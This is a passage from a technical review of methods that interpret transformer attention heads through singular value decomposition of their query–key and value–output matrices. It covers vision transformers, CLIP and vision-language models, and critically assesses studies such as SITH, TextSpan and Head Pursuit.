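The procedure is to multiply $W_Q$ by $W_K^\top$, take the SVD of the product, and substitute it into the attention score. For an attending token $x$ and an attended token $y$, leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$,

$$\text{score}(x,y)=xW_{QK}\,y^\top=\sum_{i=1}^{d_h}(x\cdot u_i)\,\sigma_i\,(y\cdot v_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is a query direction and $v_i$ is its paired key direction. Calling $v_i$ a "write direction" would be misleading, because this matrix writes nothing to the residual stream. A token that points exactly along $u_3$ gets a non-zero score only with tokens that have some component along $v_3$. Pan and colleagues describe this as the query looking for its key.

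Suppose a head has two pairs of query and key directions, with singular values 3 and 1. The attending token has components 2 and 1 along the query directions. Token A has components 1 and 0 along the key directions, and token B has 0 and 4. The score for A is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 and the score for B is 1 × 1 × 4 = 4, so the softmax gives A 88% of the attention. If the attending token's components were 1 and 2 instead, the scores would be 3 and 8, and nearly all the attention would go to B.

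The softmax depends only on differences between scores. If A and B each had 10 more along the first key direction, both scores would rise by 60 and A would still get 88% of the attention. So a pair of singular vectors has no effect on attention if all the attended tokens have the same component along its key direction, even if its singular value is large.

Components of −2 and −1 along $u_i$ and $v_i$ give the same positive product as 2 and 1, so each pair describes two matches, $u_i$ with $v_i$ and $-u_i$ with $-v_i$. The two matches can represent quite different things.

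Many models also add a fixed bias vector to every query and every key, which Pan and colleagues leave out of their analysis. The key bias adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, so the softmax cancels it. The query bias $b_Q$ adds $b_QW_K^\top y^\top$ to the score, which depends on the key and so doesn't cancel. This term favors the same keys whichever token is attending, and the SVD of $W_{QK}$ doesn't capture it.

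### Why the singular vectors survive a change of basis

It would be simpler to look at the head's own coordinates and ask what coordinate 5 of the query and coordinate 5 of the key have in common. The trouble is that these coordinates are arbitrary, because the ambiguity in $W_V$ and $W_O$ also exists in $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Take any invertible $d_h\times d_h$ matrix $A$, replace $W_Q$ with $W_QA$, and replace $W_K$ with $W_K(A^{-1})^\top$. The new product is

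$$W_QA\,A^{-1}W_K^\top=W_QW_K^\top$$

Every score stays the same, but coordinate 5 of the query is now a mixture of all the old coordinates. The singular vectors are computed from the product of the query and key matrices, so they don't change, apart from the sign flips and ties that affect any SVD.

Pan and colleagues take this as a reason to treat singular vectors as feature directions. It is a weaker reason than it sounds. Invariance makes the directions well defined, but the model may still not use them as separate units. (A later section covers the theory of when singular vectors match features.)

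### Similar and dissimilar tokens in 16 vision transformers

A common view is that attention in vision transformers groups similar patches, so patches of a dog attend to other patches of the dog. Pan and colleagues asked whether patches also attend to things unlike themselves, which could supply context. They studied 16 models from six families: the original Vision Transformer (ViT), DeiT (which learns partly from a teacher model), CLIP, and three families trained without labels (DINO, SimMIM and I-JEPA).

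Their first test used attention maps, without SVD, on the Odd-One-Out dataset, whose 2,001 images each contain a group of similar objects and one that differs. They picked one token on the odd object and one on the group, computed an attention map for each, and measured how much attention fell on the odd object, the group and the background. In most models, the tokens attended mainly to the same kind of object in the early layers, and the share of attention going to other objects or the background grew with depth.

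This result could also arise if attention only became more even. That would move attention towards the background, because an even map gives each region a share proportional to its area. Attention from one member of the group to another also counted as "same object", although the members are separate objects.

The second test needs only the weights. For each singular pair, Pan and colleagues computed the cosine between $u_i$ and $v_i$. A cosine near 1 means that tokens attend to tokens like themselves, and a cosine near 0 means that the query and key directions are unrelated. They then averaged over pairs, weighting each by its singular value. The average has a simple closed form:

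$$\overline{\cos}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i\,(u_i\cdot v_i)}{\sum_i\sigma_i}=\frac{\text{trace}(W_{QK})}{\sum_i\sigma_i}$$

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace divided by D equals the average score of a random unit vector with itself, so the measure reflects how strongly a head favours tokens similar to the one attending. For the 2 × 2 matrix from the first section, the trace is 8 and the singular values add up to 8.94, so the measure is 8 / 8.94 ≈ 0.89.

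An average of zero is ambiguous. All the pairs might link unrelated directions, or half might link similar directions and half opposite ones.

The average was high in early layers and fell with depth, reaching zero in the middle layers of some models. This agrees with the attention maps. The spreading of attention can't explain the result, because the calculation doesn't use attention maps.

The exceptions were the DINO and DeiT models, the pretrained SimMIM model and the largest ViTs, in which the average rose again in the last few layers. Pan and colleagues suggest that the training objective explains the rise. Reconstructing a hidden patch, as SimMIM does, requires consistency between neighbouring tokens, whereas classification requires evidence from across the scene. The best support is that SimMIM's late layers lost their preference for similar tokens after fine-tuning on classification,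 both in the weights and on the Odd-One-Out images. But the objective is probably only part of the explanation, because I-JEPA's encoder, also trained without labels, had no late rise, and the largest ViTs had one without SimMIM's kind of training.

Dissimilar directions can belong to the same object, as a car's wheel and door do. The third test therefore used ADE20K, a set of photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects. For each singular pair, Pan and colleagues took the five images with the strongest match. In each image, they checked whether the object with the largest component along $u_i$ per unit of area was also the one with the largest component along $v_i$ per unit of area. Again weighting by singular value, they found the two were the same object more often in early layers than in late ones, though the models varied considerably.

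### What individual pairs match

To see what a pair responds to, Pan and colleagues searched the ImageNet validation set for the eight images that produced the strongest match, then coloured each patch by its components along the query and key directions. In early layers, the pairs mostly matched colours, textures or positions. Pairs in later layers were more specific. In one DINO model, a pair in layer 6 links animal faces on the query side to eyes, noses and mouths on the key side. A pair in layer 8 links a held object, such as a fish, to the person holding it, and one in layer 10 links the background to food.

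They suggest that attending to the person may add the attribute "be held" to the fish tokens. The query–key matrix can't show whether it does, because what the fish tokens receive from the person's tokens depends on the value–output matrix.

The choice of images is a bigger concern. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so the top eight are the most extreme 0.016%. A direction that gives its largest values for fish being held could respond to shiny surfaces or outdoor scenes in the other images. The ADE20K test has the same weakness because it also uses only maxima. Sampling images from the whole range of scores would be more informative.

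A strong match may also have little effect on attention if the head's other pairs cancel it. Pan and colleagues ranked the pairs by their contribution to the attention score for one photograph of a dog, which comes closer to showing what happens on an ordinary input. They didn't test whether removing a pair changed attention.

### Whether large singular values matter most

Both the weighted cosine and the ADE20K test assume that pairs with larger singular values have more influence on attention. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, put a version of this assumption to the test. They gave each pair an importance that also depends on how much real tokens vary along its two directions:

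$$I_i=\sigma_i\sqrt{\text{Var}(x\cdot u_i)\,\text{Var}(y\cdot v_i)}$$

They then kept the top pairs in each head, up to a set share of the total, and discarded the rest without retraining. If singular values alone were a good guide, ranking the pairs by them should work about as well.

For ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, ranking by singular value worked nearly as well as the new ranking. The full model classified 81.08% of ImageNet images correctly. With 30% of the total discarded in three middle layers, accuracy was 76.86% under the new ranking and 76.12% when ranking by singular value. The gap was much larger for RoBERTa, a text model. On questions about news articles, the intact model scored 70.81. The same cut in four middle layers reduced the score to 59.77 under the new ranking and 20.73 when ranking by singular value, even though ranking by singular value kept about ten more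 of each head's 64 pairs.

So Pan and colleagues' weighting may be tolerable for image models like theirs, although the evidence comes from three layers of one model. Applying it to a decoder that also processes text would be risky.

The new importance score is also flawed, because it is zero whenever the queries don't vary along $u_i$, even if the keys vary a lot along $v_i$. Such a pair still affects attention by drawing every token towards the same keys. For example, a head could use it to make all tokens attend to the most prominent object.

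Token vectors are also anisotropic, meaning that they tend to point in broadly similar directions. Query and key directions that both lean towards the shared component have a positive cosine even if they don't match any content. Pan and colleagues measured the average cosine between the centre tokens of different images and found it positive in every model. When they subtracted this average from the weighted cosines, the decline with depth remained, but the heads looked less biased towards similar tokens. The correction is rough because it subtracts a property of tokens from a property of weights. The trend across layers is therefore more reliable than the claim that any particular layer prefers similar tokens.

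### Text queries and image keys

In a generative VLM, each decoder head applies the same query and key weights to image and text tokens (*Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, 2025). Decoder tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so when the image comes first, text tokens can attend to image tokens but not the reverse. The cross-modal matches are therefore between text queries and image keys. But the SVD of $W_{QK}$ also covers text–text and image–image matches, and a pair of singular vectors with a large singular value may contribute only to those.

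Rotary position encoding, which effectively gives every distance between tokens its own query–key matrix, is a more basic complication. It groups the $d_h$ coordinates of each query and key into planes of two and rotates every plane by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between tokens $\Delta$ positions apart becomes

$$\text{score}_\Delta(x,y)=x\,W_QR_\Delta W_K^\top\,y^\top$$

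where $R_\Delta$ contains the rotations, so the singular pairs also change with distance. The plain product $W_QW_K^\top$ is the matrix for $\Delta=0$, which applies only when a token attends to itself, so no text token ever uses it on an image token.

The simplest case is a head with a single plane, whose query and key weights both select the same two coordinates of the stream. At distance zero, a token matches tokens similar to it, and the weighted cosine is 1. The weighted cosine is 0 at a distance where the plane has turned by 90°, and −1 where it has turned by 180°. The same weights would therefore count as grouping at one distance and as the opposite at another.

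How much this matters depends on the plane. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 64 planes per head and 576 image tokens. The fastest plane makes about 92 full turns between the first image token and the last, while the slowest turns by less than 4°. The distance-zero matrix is therefore a good approximation for the whole image in the slow planes but of little use in the fast ones.

The rotation also weakens the argument from invariance. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026), the only changes of basis that preserve all the scores are those that rotate and rescale each plane separately. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives the same restriction. With $d_h=128$, the number of free parameters in the change of basis drops from 16,384 to 128. The planes are therefore meaningful, since no permitted change can mix them. The product $W_QW_K^\top$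 also no longer determines what the head does, because two heads can share it and still give different scores at every distance except zero.

Sanyal and colleagues point out that the rotation happens inside the head, so the head can read the same set of stream directions at every distance. Only the pairing and the gains change. In the language model Llama-2-7B, they used the distance-zero matrix to choose which pairs to discard. Discarding pairs in layers 8–11, which their method had flagged as redundant, raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 5.47 to 5.58, while discarding them in layers 4–7 raised it to 8.11. This is evidence that the matrix helps to locate layers that can lose pairs with little increase in error. It is weaker evidence that the matrix identifies the right pairs, because they did not compare its ranking with another on this model.

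Their formula for the shortened weights also causes a problem in rotary models, where it normally alters the scores even if no pair is dropped. This follows from the result of Tran and colleagues, because rewriting queries and keys in singular coordinates is a general change of basis. Projecting the original $W_Q$ and $W_K$ onto the retained directions avoids the problem.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested the distance-zero matrix, $W_QW_K^\top$, on a toy model with known features. They trained one rotary head to respond to three feature pairs at any distance and to a fourth pair by an amount that varied with distance. The matrix's singular vectors aligned with all four pairs. After training, the three position-independent pairs were in slowly rotating planes, and the fourth was in the plane whose rotation speed matched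 its variation with distance. However, the sequences had only 16 positions, far fewer than an image takes up. Computing directions from keys after the rotation is not a simple alternative, since *AttSVD* (2026) warns that such directions mix position with content.

Grouped-query attention also makes key directions harder to compare between heads. In the language model Qwen3-8B, four query heads share each key matrix, so their key directions all lie in the same 128-dimensional subspace. Finding a similar key direction in all four is therefore much weaker evidence than finding one in four heads that don't share a key matrix.

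Image keys and text keys occupy different regions of the key space, even though the same matrix produces them. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (*MaLoRA*, 2025) measured the gap with maximum mean discrepancy, which is near zero when two sets of vectors have the same distribution. In the first decoder layer, on one benchmark, the discrepancy was 0.94 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.57 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.76 for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with only 0.01 between two random halves of the image keys. They argue that the gap leads these models to favour text over images.

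Because of the modality gap, image tokens may share a large component along the singular vector $v_i$. This component raises or lowers all their scores together, which changes how much attention the image gets as a whole but not how that attention is divided among patches. An analyst who wants to know which image features a word attends to should first subtract the average image key, then check which singular pairs' scores still vary across patches.

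### The nearest work on generative VLMs

Researchers already use this decomposition to study text-only models. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), for example, combines the singular pairs of $W_{QK}$ with a breakdown of each token's vector into the outputs of earlier components. There seems to be no comparable work on multimodal decoders. It is less clear whether anyone has decomposed the query–key weights of cross-attention layers, a different design in which text tokens attend to image features through dedicated weights.

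The closest study, *Vision Token Pruning via Query-Vision Interaction Decomposition* (Athi, Ankireddy and colleagues, 2026), decomposes attention scores rather than weight matrices. It aims to save computation by discarding most image tokens early. For each head in the third decoder layer, it computes the scores between the question's queries and the image's keys, leaving out the rotation, and takes the SVD of the resulting matrix. The singular vectors assign weights to words and patches, and are specific to one question and one image. The singular values fall quickly. For "What animal is wearing the hat?", the first four pairs of singular vectors put most weight on words such as "animal" and "hat", and the remaining pairs on words such as "is" and "the".

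They scored each patch by its squared weights in the first 16 pairs, ignoring the singular values, and kept the 64 highest-scoring patches of 576. LLaVA-1.5-7B retained 91.1% of its benchmark performance. It retained only 70.3% when they weighted the pairs by their squared singular values, and 62.2% when they used the first pair alone. One possible reason is that the leading pair mostly captures an offset common to all the patches, which would not affect the softmax output.

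The two versions differ in more than weighting, because the weighted version pooled the heads into one matrix while the unweighted version treated each head separately. Athi and colleagues also credit the result to a few dominant pairs, but a matrix with one row per question token has at most as many pairs as the question has tokens. For any question of 16 tokens or fewer, their method keeps every pair, so the benefit must come from counting them equally.

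## Decomposing value–output matrices: naming what a head writes

The SVD of a head's value–output matrix $W_{VO}$ splits what the head adds to the attending token into write directions. In CLIP's ViT-L/14, a write direction is a list of 1,024 numbers that is not interpretable by itself. To name it, researchers need to compare it with vectors whose meaning they already know, such as a language model's unembedding vectors or, in CLIP, the text encoder's outputs for words and phrases.

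In 2022, researchers decomposed the value–output matrices of GPT-2, a text-only model. They multiplied each write direction by the unembedding matrix and listed the highest-scoring words. In later layers, many lists had an obvious theme. One head, for example, had separate directions for writing, recordings and social media. Lists from random matrices had no such themes. The list for a head's first direction was often just common words, and the two signs of a direction could have opposite meanings, such as fire and ice.

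### TextSpan: labels for whole heads

Each attention head in CLIP's image encoder adds a vector to the class token. Multiplying that vector by the image projector gives the head's contribution to the image embedding, in the same space as the text embeddings. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used these contributions to label heads from their activations.

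They began by measuring which shares matter. Replacing a share with its average over many images removes the information specific to any one image. Doing this for all the feed-forward networks at once lowered ViT-L/14's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the shares of all but the last four attention layers also had little effect, but replacing those of the last four reduced accuracy drastically. These tests measure only direct contributions, since the earlier layers still provide input to the last four.

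Their labelling algorithm, TextSpan, takes a head's shares for many images and a list of candidate descriptions, in this case 3,498 sentences from ChatGPT such as "Image with a red color". For each description, TextSpan computes the dot product of its text embedding with the head's share for every image, then the variance of these dot products. The description with the highest variance becomes the first label. TextSpan then removes that description's direction from the shares and from the other descriptions' embeddings, and repeats. The procedure resembles PCA, except that every component has to come from a sentence.

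Some heads got very uniform labels. The top five for head 8 in layer 22 were photos with the letters V, F, D, T and X, while those for head 11 in layer 21 were places, from the Arizona desert to Seoul. Head 9 in layer 22, by contrast, got a mix of food, soap bubbles, a music performance, embracing hands and futuristic technology. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that a head with such mixed labels may have no single role, may need descriptions that weren't on the list, or may only make sense together with other heads.

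To check how much the labels capture, they projected each head's share from the last four layers onto 60 descriptions chosen for that head, and replaced everything else with averages. Accuracy was 72.77%, close to the original 75.25%. But a head in this model can write to only about 64 dimensions, and TextSpan first projects the descriptions into that space, so almost any 60 directions would span nearly all of it. Smaller sets give better evidence, and at every size from 10 to 60, the ChatGPT sentences preserved more accuracy than common English words or random vectors did.

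The list of sentences also affects the labels. After seeing the first batch, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more sentences of certain kinds, including ones about colours and letters. A head is more likely to look like a colour head if the list contains many sentences about colours.

### SITH: from weights to the shared space

A label such as "colours" doesn't say which part of the head writes red and which writes blue. TextSpan can also miss anything that doesn't vary in its images. Gentile and colleagues address both problems with SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), which labels individual write directions from the weights. For each head, it works as follows:

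1. Fold the layer normalisation into the head's weights.
2. Multiply the folded value and output weights to get $W_{VO}$.
3. Take the SVD to get the write directions $v_i$.
4. Apply CLIP's final layer normalisation and its image projector to each $v_i$, so that it lands in the shared space.
5. Correct for the modality gap, the offset between image vectors and text vectors in that space.
6. Write the result as a sum of a few concept embeddings with non-negative coefficients.

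Steps 4 and 5 turn a write direction $v$ into $\hat v$, and a concept's text embedding $t$ into $\hat t$:

$$\hat v=\text{norm}\big(\text{norm}(\text{LN}(v)W_i)-\mu_{\text{image}}\big),\qquad \hat t=\text{norm}\big(\text{norm}(t)-\mu_{\text{text}}\big)$$

Here "norm" scales a vector to length one, LN is the final layer normalisation, and $\mu_{\text{image}}$ and $\mu_{\text{text}}$ are the average image and text embeddings. The text average comes from the concept list. The image average comes from CC12M, a large collection of captioned web images, according to the supplement by Gentile and colleagues. SITH's decomposition is "data-free", as they describe the method, but its labels depend on this one image average.

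The correction is also slightly odd for write directions. Gentile and colleagues borrowed it from a method for explaining whole image embeddings, which contain the average image vector. A write direction is a single addition to such an embedding, so it has no obvious offset to remove. Subtracting $\mu_{\text{image}}$ shifts every direction the same way, away from the average image.

The subtraction also makes the sign of $v$ matter. The SVD's choice between $v$ and $-v$ is arbitrary, and a head writes along both. After centring, the two are no longer exact opposites, and with non-negative coefficients they can get quite different lists of concepts. SITH labels only the sign that the SVD returns. If a direction were like the one for fire and ice in GPT-2, the label would describe only one of its two concepts.

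### COMP: choosing the concepts

The easiest way to name $\hat v$ is to list its nearest concepts. Gentile and colleagues give the example of a direction that stands for "a red apple" when the concept list contains "red" and "apple" but not "red apple". The nearest concept is then one or the other, and neither is right on its own. The nearest five concepts may all be near-synonyms for "apple", which still leaves out "red".

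Matching pursuit solves this by choosing concepts one at a time. After each choice, it subtracts the part of the target that the chosen concepts explain and looks for the concept that best matches the remainder. Once "apple" is in the set, "red" matches the remainder better than another word for apples. The version with non-negative coefficients is called non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit (NNOMP). It fits the target well, but the concepts it chooses may be largely unrelated to each other.

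Gentile and colleagues therefore add a preference for related concepts and call the result Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP). Let $S$ be the set of concepts chosen so far and $r$ the remainder, or residual. At the start, $S$ is empty and $r=\hat v$. Each round has three steps:

1. Give every unused concept a score and add the highest-scoring one to $S$:

$$\text{score}(\hat t_i)=r\cdot\hat t_i+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\hat t_i\cdot\hat t_j$$

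2. Refit the coefficients of all the concepts in $S$, by finding the $c_j\ge 0$ that minimise $\lVert\hat v-\sum_{j\in S}c_j\hat t_j\rVert^2$.
3. Update the residual to $r=\hat v-\sum_{j\in S}c_j\hat t_j$.

The loop stops after $K$ rounds. The first term of the score measures how well a concept matches the residual, and the second measures its average similarity to the concepts already chosen. The second term is zero in the first round, when $S$ is empty. With $\lambda=0$, COMP is the same as NNOMP.

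For the first write direction of head 8 in layer 23, with $K=5$ and $\lambda=0.3$, the first round selects the concept nearest to the target. The published list gives the final coefficients without the order of selection, but "pink red" has the largest coefficient and was probably first. For the second round, suppose that "scarlet reds" has a dot product of 0.12 with the residual and a similarity of 0.6 to "pink red", while "Christmas" has 0.16 and 0.2 (all four numbers are invented). NNOMP would choose "Christmas", which matches the residual better. COMP would choose "scarlet reds", because 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.30 is higher than 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.22. Refitting then lowers the coefficient of "pink red" if the two concepts overlap. In later rounds, the second term averages similarity over all the concepts chosen so far, so one unrelated concept has less influence on later choices.

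After five rounds, the actual result was:

| Concept | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| pink red | 0.314 |
| red telephone | 0.157 |
| red and white factors | 0.150 |
| scarlet reds | 0.147 |
| red background | 0.137 |

Gentile and colleagues summarise this direction as "red". They label the head's next four write directions purple, blue, orange and yellow-blue, so SITH separates colours within what looks like a single colour head. They found similar colour heads in a smaller and a larger CLIP model.

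The read directions of the same head are harder to interpret. Their labels are also colours, but they don't match the labels of the paired write directions. In the third pair, the read direction is labelled "yellow" and the write direction "blue", which would mean that a yellow patch pushes the image's vector towards blue. Gentile and colleagues treat such pairs as semantically aligned because both labels are colours. The read labels may instead be less accurate, because the image projector is meant for the output of the last layer, whereas read directions apply to the residual stream before the head has added anything. In the last layer, the reconstructions of read directions were slightly worse than those of write directions.

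### How well the words fit

The main evaluation covers the last four layers of the ViT-L/14 model from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Each layer has 16 heads, and each head has 64 write directions, for a total of 4,096 directions. The concept list is ConceptNet 5.5, a database of 1.35 million words and phrases.

Gentile and colleagues scored each explanation for fidelity and coherence. Fidelity is the cosine similarity between the original write direction and the one rebuilt from its concepts and mapped back to the residual stream. For coherence, they asked GPT-5-mini to rate from 1 to 5 how clearly the concepts point to a single theme. They used between 5 and 50 concepts per direction. Choosing the nearest concepts gave the most coherent explanations but low fidelity, and adding more concepts barely raised it. NNOMP had high fidelity but was less coherent. COMP came between the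 two on both measures, which they consider the best balance.

The coherence score can't show whether a label is correct. The language model is given only the concepts and their coefficients, so five synonyms for the wrong concept would still score 5. COMP also selects concepts partly for their similarity to each other, so its higher coherence score than NNOMP's is unsurprising.

Fidelity is a better test of correctness, but averaged over the four layers, it stays below 0.7 for all methods, even with 50 concepts. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, the concepts account for only 49% of the direction's squared length. Gentile and colleagues think some directions contain "noisy" information that no human concept describes.

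The published coefficients also give an upper limit on how well an individual explanation fits. After a non-negative least-squares fit to a unit vector, the cosine similarity between the target and the reconstruction equals the reconstruction's length. Since the concept vectors have length one, that length can't exceed the sum of the coefficients. The sum is 0.91 for the red direction, so the fit could be good. It is only 0.49 for a direction in layer 21 with the concepts "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california", so these concepts account for at most 24% of the direction's squared length. In head 11 of layer 23, the first write direction has the label "the letter M" and concepts such as "mcos" and "msfc". Its coefficients add up to 0.38, so its concepts account for at most 15% of its squared length.

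Some fit is inevitable with so many concepts. If 1.35 million concept vectors pointed in random directions in CLIP's 768-dimensional space, the nearest one would have a cosine similarity of about 0.18 to any target, and five chosen by matching pursuit would reach about 0.39. These are rough estimates because real concept vectors are clustered, but the letter M example fits no better. Its list of concepts seems unlikely to be a coincidence, since four of the five start with "m" and the other with the Greek letter µ. But COMP's second term would also make the list for a random direction more coherent. Running COMP on random directions, similar to the 2022 check with random matrices, would measure this effect, but the published evaluation has no such control.

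The same concern applies to the choice of concept list. ConceptNet gave higher fidelity than three smaller lists, including TextSpan's 3,498 sentences, for every method and every number of concepts. A list almost 400 times as long as TextSpan's would be expected to score higher whether or not its concepts were better. But a short list also limits SITH, which can't find a concept that isn't on the list. Gentile and colleagues point out that two of the smaller lists exclude sexual and violent terms, so using them would hide any directions for such content. ConceptNet includes those terms, but it has few for low-level patterns such as edges.

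### Checks against classification and images

Another test replaced the write directions in the last layer with their reconstructions and measured classification accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed on ImageNet and three datasets of pets, cars and flowers. This can happen despite the modest fidelity because CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with text embeddings of the class names. A reconstruction made from text embeddings can lose much of a direction and still retain what affects those comparisons. The result supports the view that the missing part has little to do with naming objects. The missing part isn't necessarily noise, because it might matter for comparing two images. The test left the rest of the model unchanged, including every earlier layer.

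To test the labels more directly, Gentile and colleagues searched CC12M for the images whose class-token vectors were closest to each direction. They gave four images and the list of concepts to a VLM, which rated the match from 0 to 2. Average scores were high in all four layers and highest in the last. TextSpan's labels scored lower, whether they came from its own sentences or from ConceptNet. However, the comparison puts TextSpan at a disadvantage because it describes a whole head, not a single direction.

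The rating was lenient because the VLM was instructed to consider symbolic and metaphorical connections and to "be imaginative", and because two images showing the same listed concept were enough for full marks. Scores for shuffled labels would show how often the VLM finds a connection by chance. The test also uses only the most extreme images, as with the query–key pairs in the previous section.

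The class token's vector contains contributions from every layer up to that point, so even if all the closest images to a direction are red, this shows only that the direction is associated with red in the residual stream, not that this head added the information about red. The images are still useful where the fit is weak. For the letter head, many of the closest images had watermarks containing the letters in the labels, which is hard to explain if the labels are arbitrary.

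Some lists remain strange. The top-weighted concept for a read direction labelled "yellowish" is "ground zeroes", and the list for a yellow-blue write direction includes "nashville warbler", "navy look" and "facebook sl s". The warbler is partly yellow and Facebook's logo is blue, so these can be reasonable matches in a space trained on captions. Readers have to supply these connections themselves, though, and could find similar ones for many wrong lists.

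Both fidelity and coherence fall from the last layer to the earlier ones. Gentile and colleagues suggest that earlier layers handle simpler patterns, which ConceptNet describes poorly, and that the image projector suits their residual stream less well. They did not apply the method to the first 20 of the 24 layers, and they leave feed-forward networks and query–key matrices to future work. (They also used the labels to edit CLIP and to study fine-tuning, which a later section covers.)

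### Head Pursuit: scoring heads in generative VLMs

In a generative VLM, the decoder's unembedding matrix can replace CLIP's text embeddings. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca et al., 2025) uses this matrix to find the decoder heads most closely associated with a topic. The method uses matching pursuit but no SVD. Like TextSpan, it works on activations and describes whole heads.

They run the model on many samples and record what one head adds to the residual stream, averaged over the tokens of each sample. For images, the average covers the image patches. Each round then selects one vocabulary token for all the samples together:

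$$j^*=\arg\max_j\sum_n\left|D_j\cdot R_n\right|$$

Here $D_j$ is the unembedding vector of token $j$, and $R_n$ is the part of the head's output for sample $n$ that the tokens chosen so far don't explain. After each choice, a least-squares fit updates the coefficients, which can be negative and differ from sample to sample. Basile and colleagues relate this to the logit lens, a standard technique that multiplies an internal vector by the unembedding matrix and reads off the top words. It corresponds to one round of this procedure on one sample.

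Using several rounds reduces repetition. For one head in the language model Mistral-7B, the method returned "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". The logit lens returned "American" twice, along with "Americans", "America" and "California".

To score heads for a topic, Basile and colleagues keep only the unembedding vectors of relevant words, such as colour names. They run the pursuit on this short list, typically for 50 rounds, and rank the heads by the share of each head's output variance that the words explain. They then test the ranking by reversing the sign of the top heads' outputs while the model runs.

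The table gives accuracy, as a percentage of the original, on six image classification tasks after reversing 32 heads. The words were the class names. "Logit lens" means the heads that gave those words the highest average logits, and "random" is the median for ten sets of other heads from the same layers.

| Task | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Head Pursuit | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, logit lens | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, random | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Head Pursuit | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random |
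|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12 | 14 | 99 | 0 | 100 |
| House numbers | 17 | 24 | 102 | 1 | 98 |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 7 | 88 | 0 | 38 |
| Satellite images | 42 | 66 | 74 | 51 | 70 |
| Aerial scenes | 46 | 48 | 93 | 48 | 73 |
| Textures | 58 | 102 | 96 | 18 | 53 |

The digit results are striking because 32 heads are only about 3% of those in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. But the logit lens does nearly as well on digits, so most of the effect doesn't depend on using matching pursuit. Matching pursuit has its clearest advantage on textures and satellite images. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has fewer heads, reversing random heads also lowers performance considerably on four of the six tasks, so only part of the loss is specific to the chosen heads.

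The method also worked on image captions. Reversing 16 colour heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B reduced the number of colour words to 18% of the original, while a standard measure of caption quality remained at 91%. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Multiplying the outputs of 32 colour heads by five raised colour words to 244%.

The vocabulary contains fragments as well as words, which causes a practical problem. When Basile and colleagues looked for heads associated with sentiment in Gemma 3, a VLM from Google, fragments of longer words led them to heads that specialised in writing single letters, so they had to restrict their word list to words that are single tokens.

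It is also unclear whether a head that scores highly for digits recognises them in the image or merely promotes digit tokens in the answer, because the unembedding vectors used for scoring correspond to output tokens. Reversing the head would impair digit tasks in either case. Reversing the digit heads also reduced accuracy on traffic signs. Basile and colleagues attribute this to number recognition, but the names of speed-limit signs also contain numbers. They reversed the heads at both text and image tokens, and suggest restricting future interventions to the image patches. That would help to separate the two explanations, especially with questions whose answers depend on a digit in the image but don't contain one.

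## Checking that a singular vector stands for a feature

The labels in the last two sections, such as "red" for a write direction or "animal faces" for a query direction, are only useful if the model itself relies on those directions. The decomposition alone can't show this, because every matrix has singular vectors, even one filled with random numbers. There are also many other ways to split a head's attention scores into 64 terms. For any orthogonal 64 × 64 matrix $R$,

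$$W_{QK}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i^\top v_i=\sum_k\Big(\sum_i R_{ki}\,u_i\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\sum_i R_{ki}\,\sigma_i\,v_i\Big)$$

Every choice of $R$ gives exactly the same scores. What distinguishes the SVD is that its query directions are all perpendicular to each other, and so are its key directions. But nothing in the mathematics forces a model's features to be perpendicular. (A feature here means a direction that stands for something and that the model uses.)

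### A toy model with known features

Nobody has a list of a real model's features to compare with its singular vectors, so Franco and colleagues trained a tiny model whose features they could observe directly. Its standard version has 20 features, each a vector of 10 numbers. Each token is the sum of the features present in it, each multiplied by a random strength between 0 and 1.

The model learns the feature vectors during training, and its loss has two parts. The first is the error in recovering the feature strengths from the token, which is smaller when the features overlap less. The second is a single attention head's error in reproducing a target pattern, such as "tokens with feature A attend to tokens with feature B".

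Without the head, the 20 features formed 10 pairs of opposite vectors, one per dimension. This arrangement is isotropic, so the features cover all directions equally. When Franco and colleagues added a head and trained it on a single pair of features, A and B, its query–key matrix ended up with one large singular value. The query direction lined up with A and the key direction with B. A and B also became perpendicular to all the other features.

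They also prove a theorem about this case. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the features that occur in attending tokens and $y_1,\dots,y_N$ those in attended tokens, and suppose the head should respond to $x_1$ paired with $y_1$. With $\Sigma_X=\sum_i x_i^\top x_i$ and $\Sigma_Y=\sum_i y_i^\top y_i$, the best query–key matrix has rank one, and its singular vectors are

$$u_1\propto x_1\Sigma_X^{-1},\qquad v_1\propto y_1\Sigma_Y^{-1}$$

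These are the covariance-whitened features. If the features are isotropic, $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are multiples of the identity matrix, and the singular vectors point exactly along $x_1$ and $y_1$.

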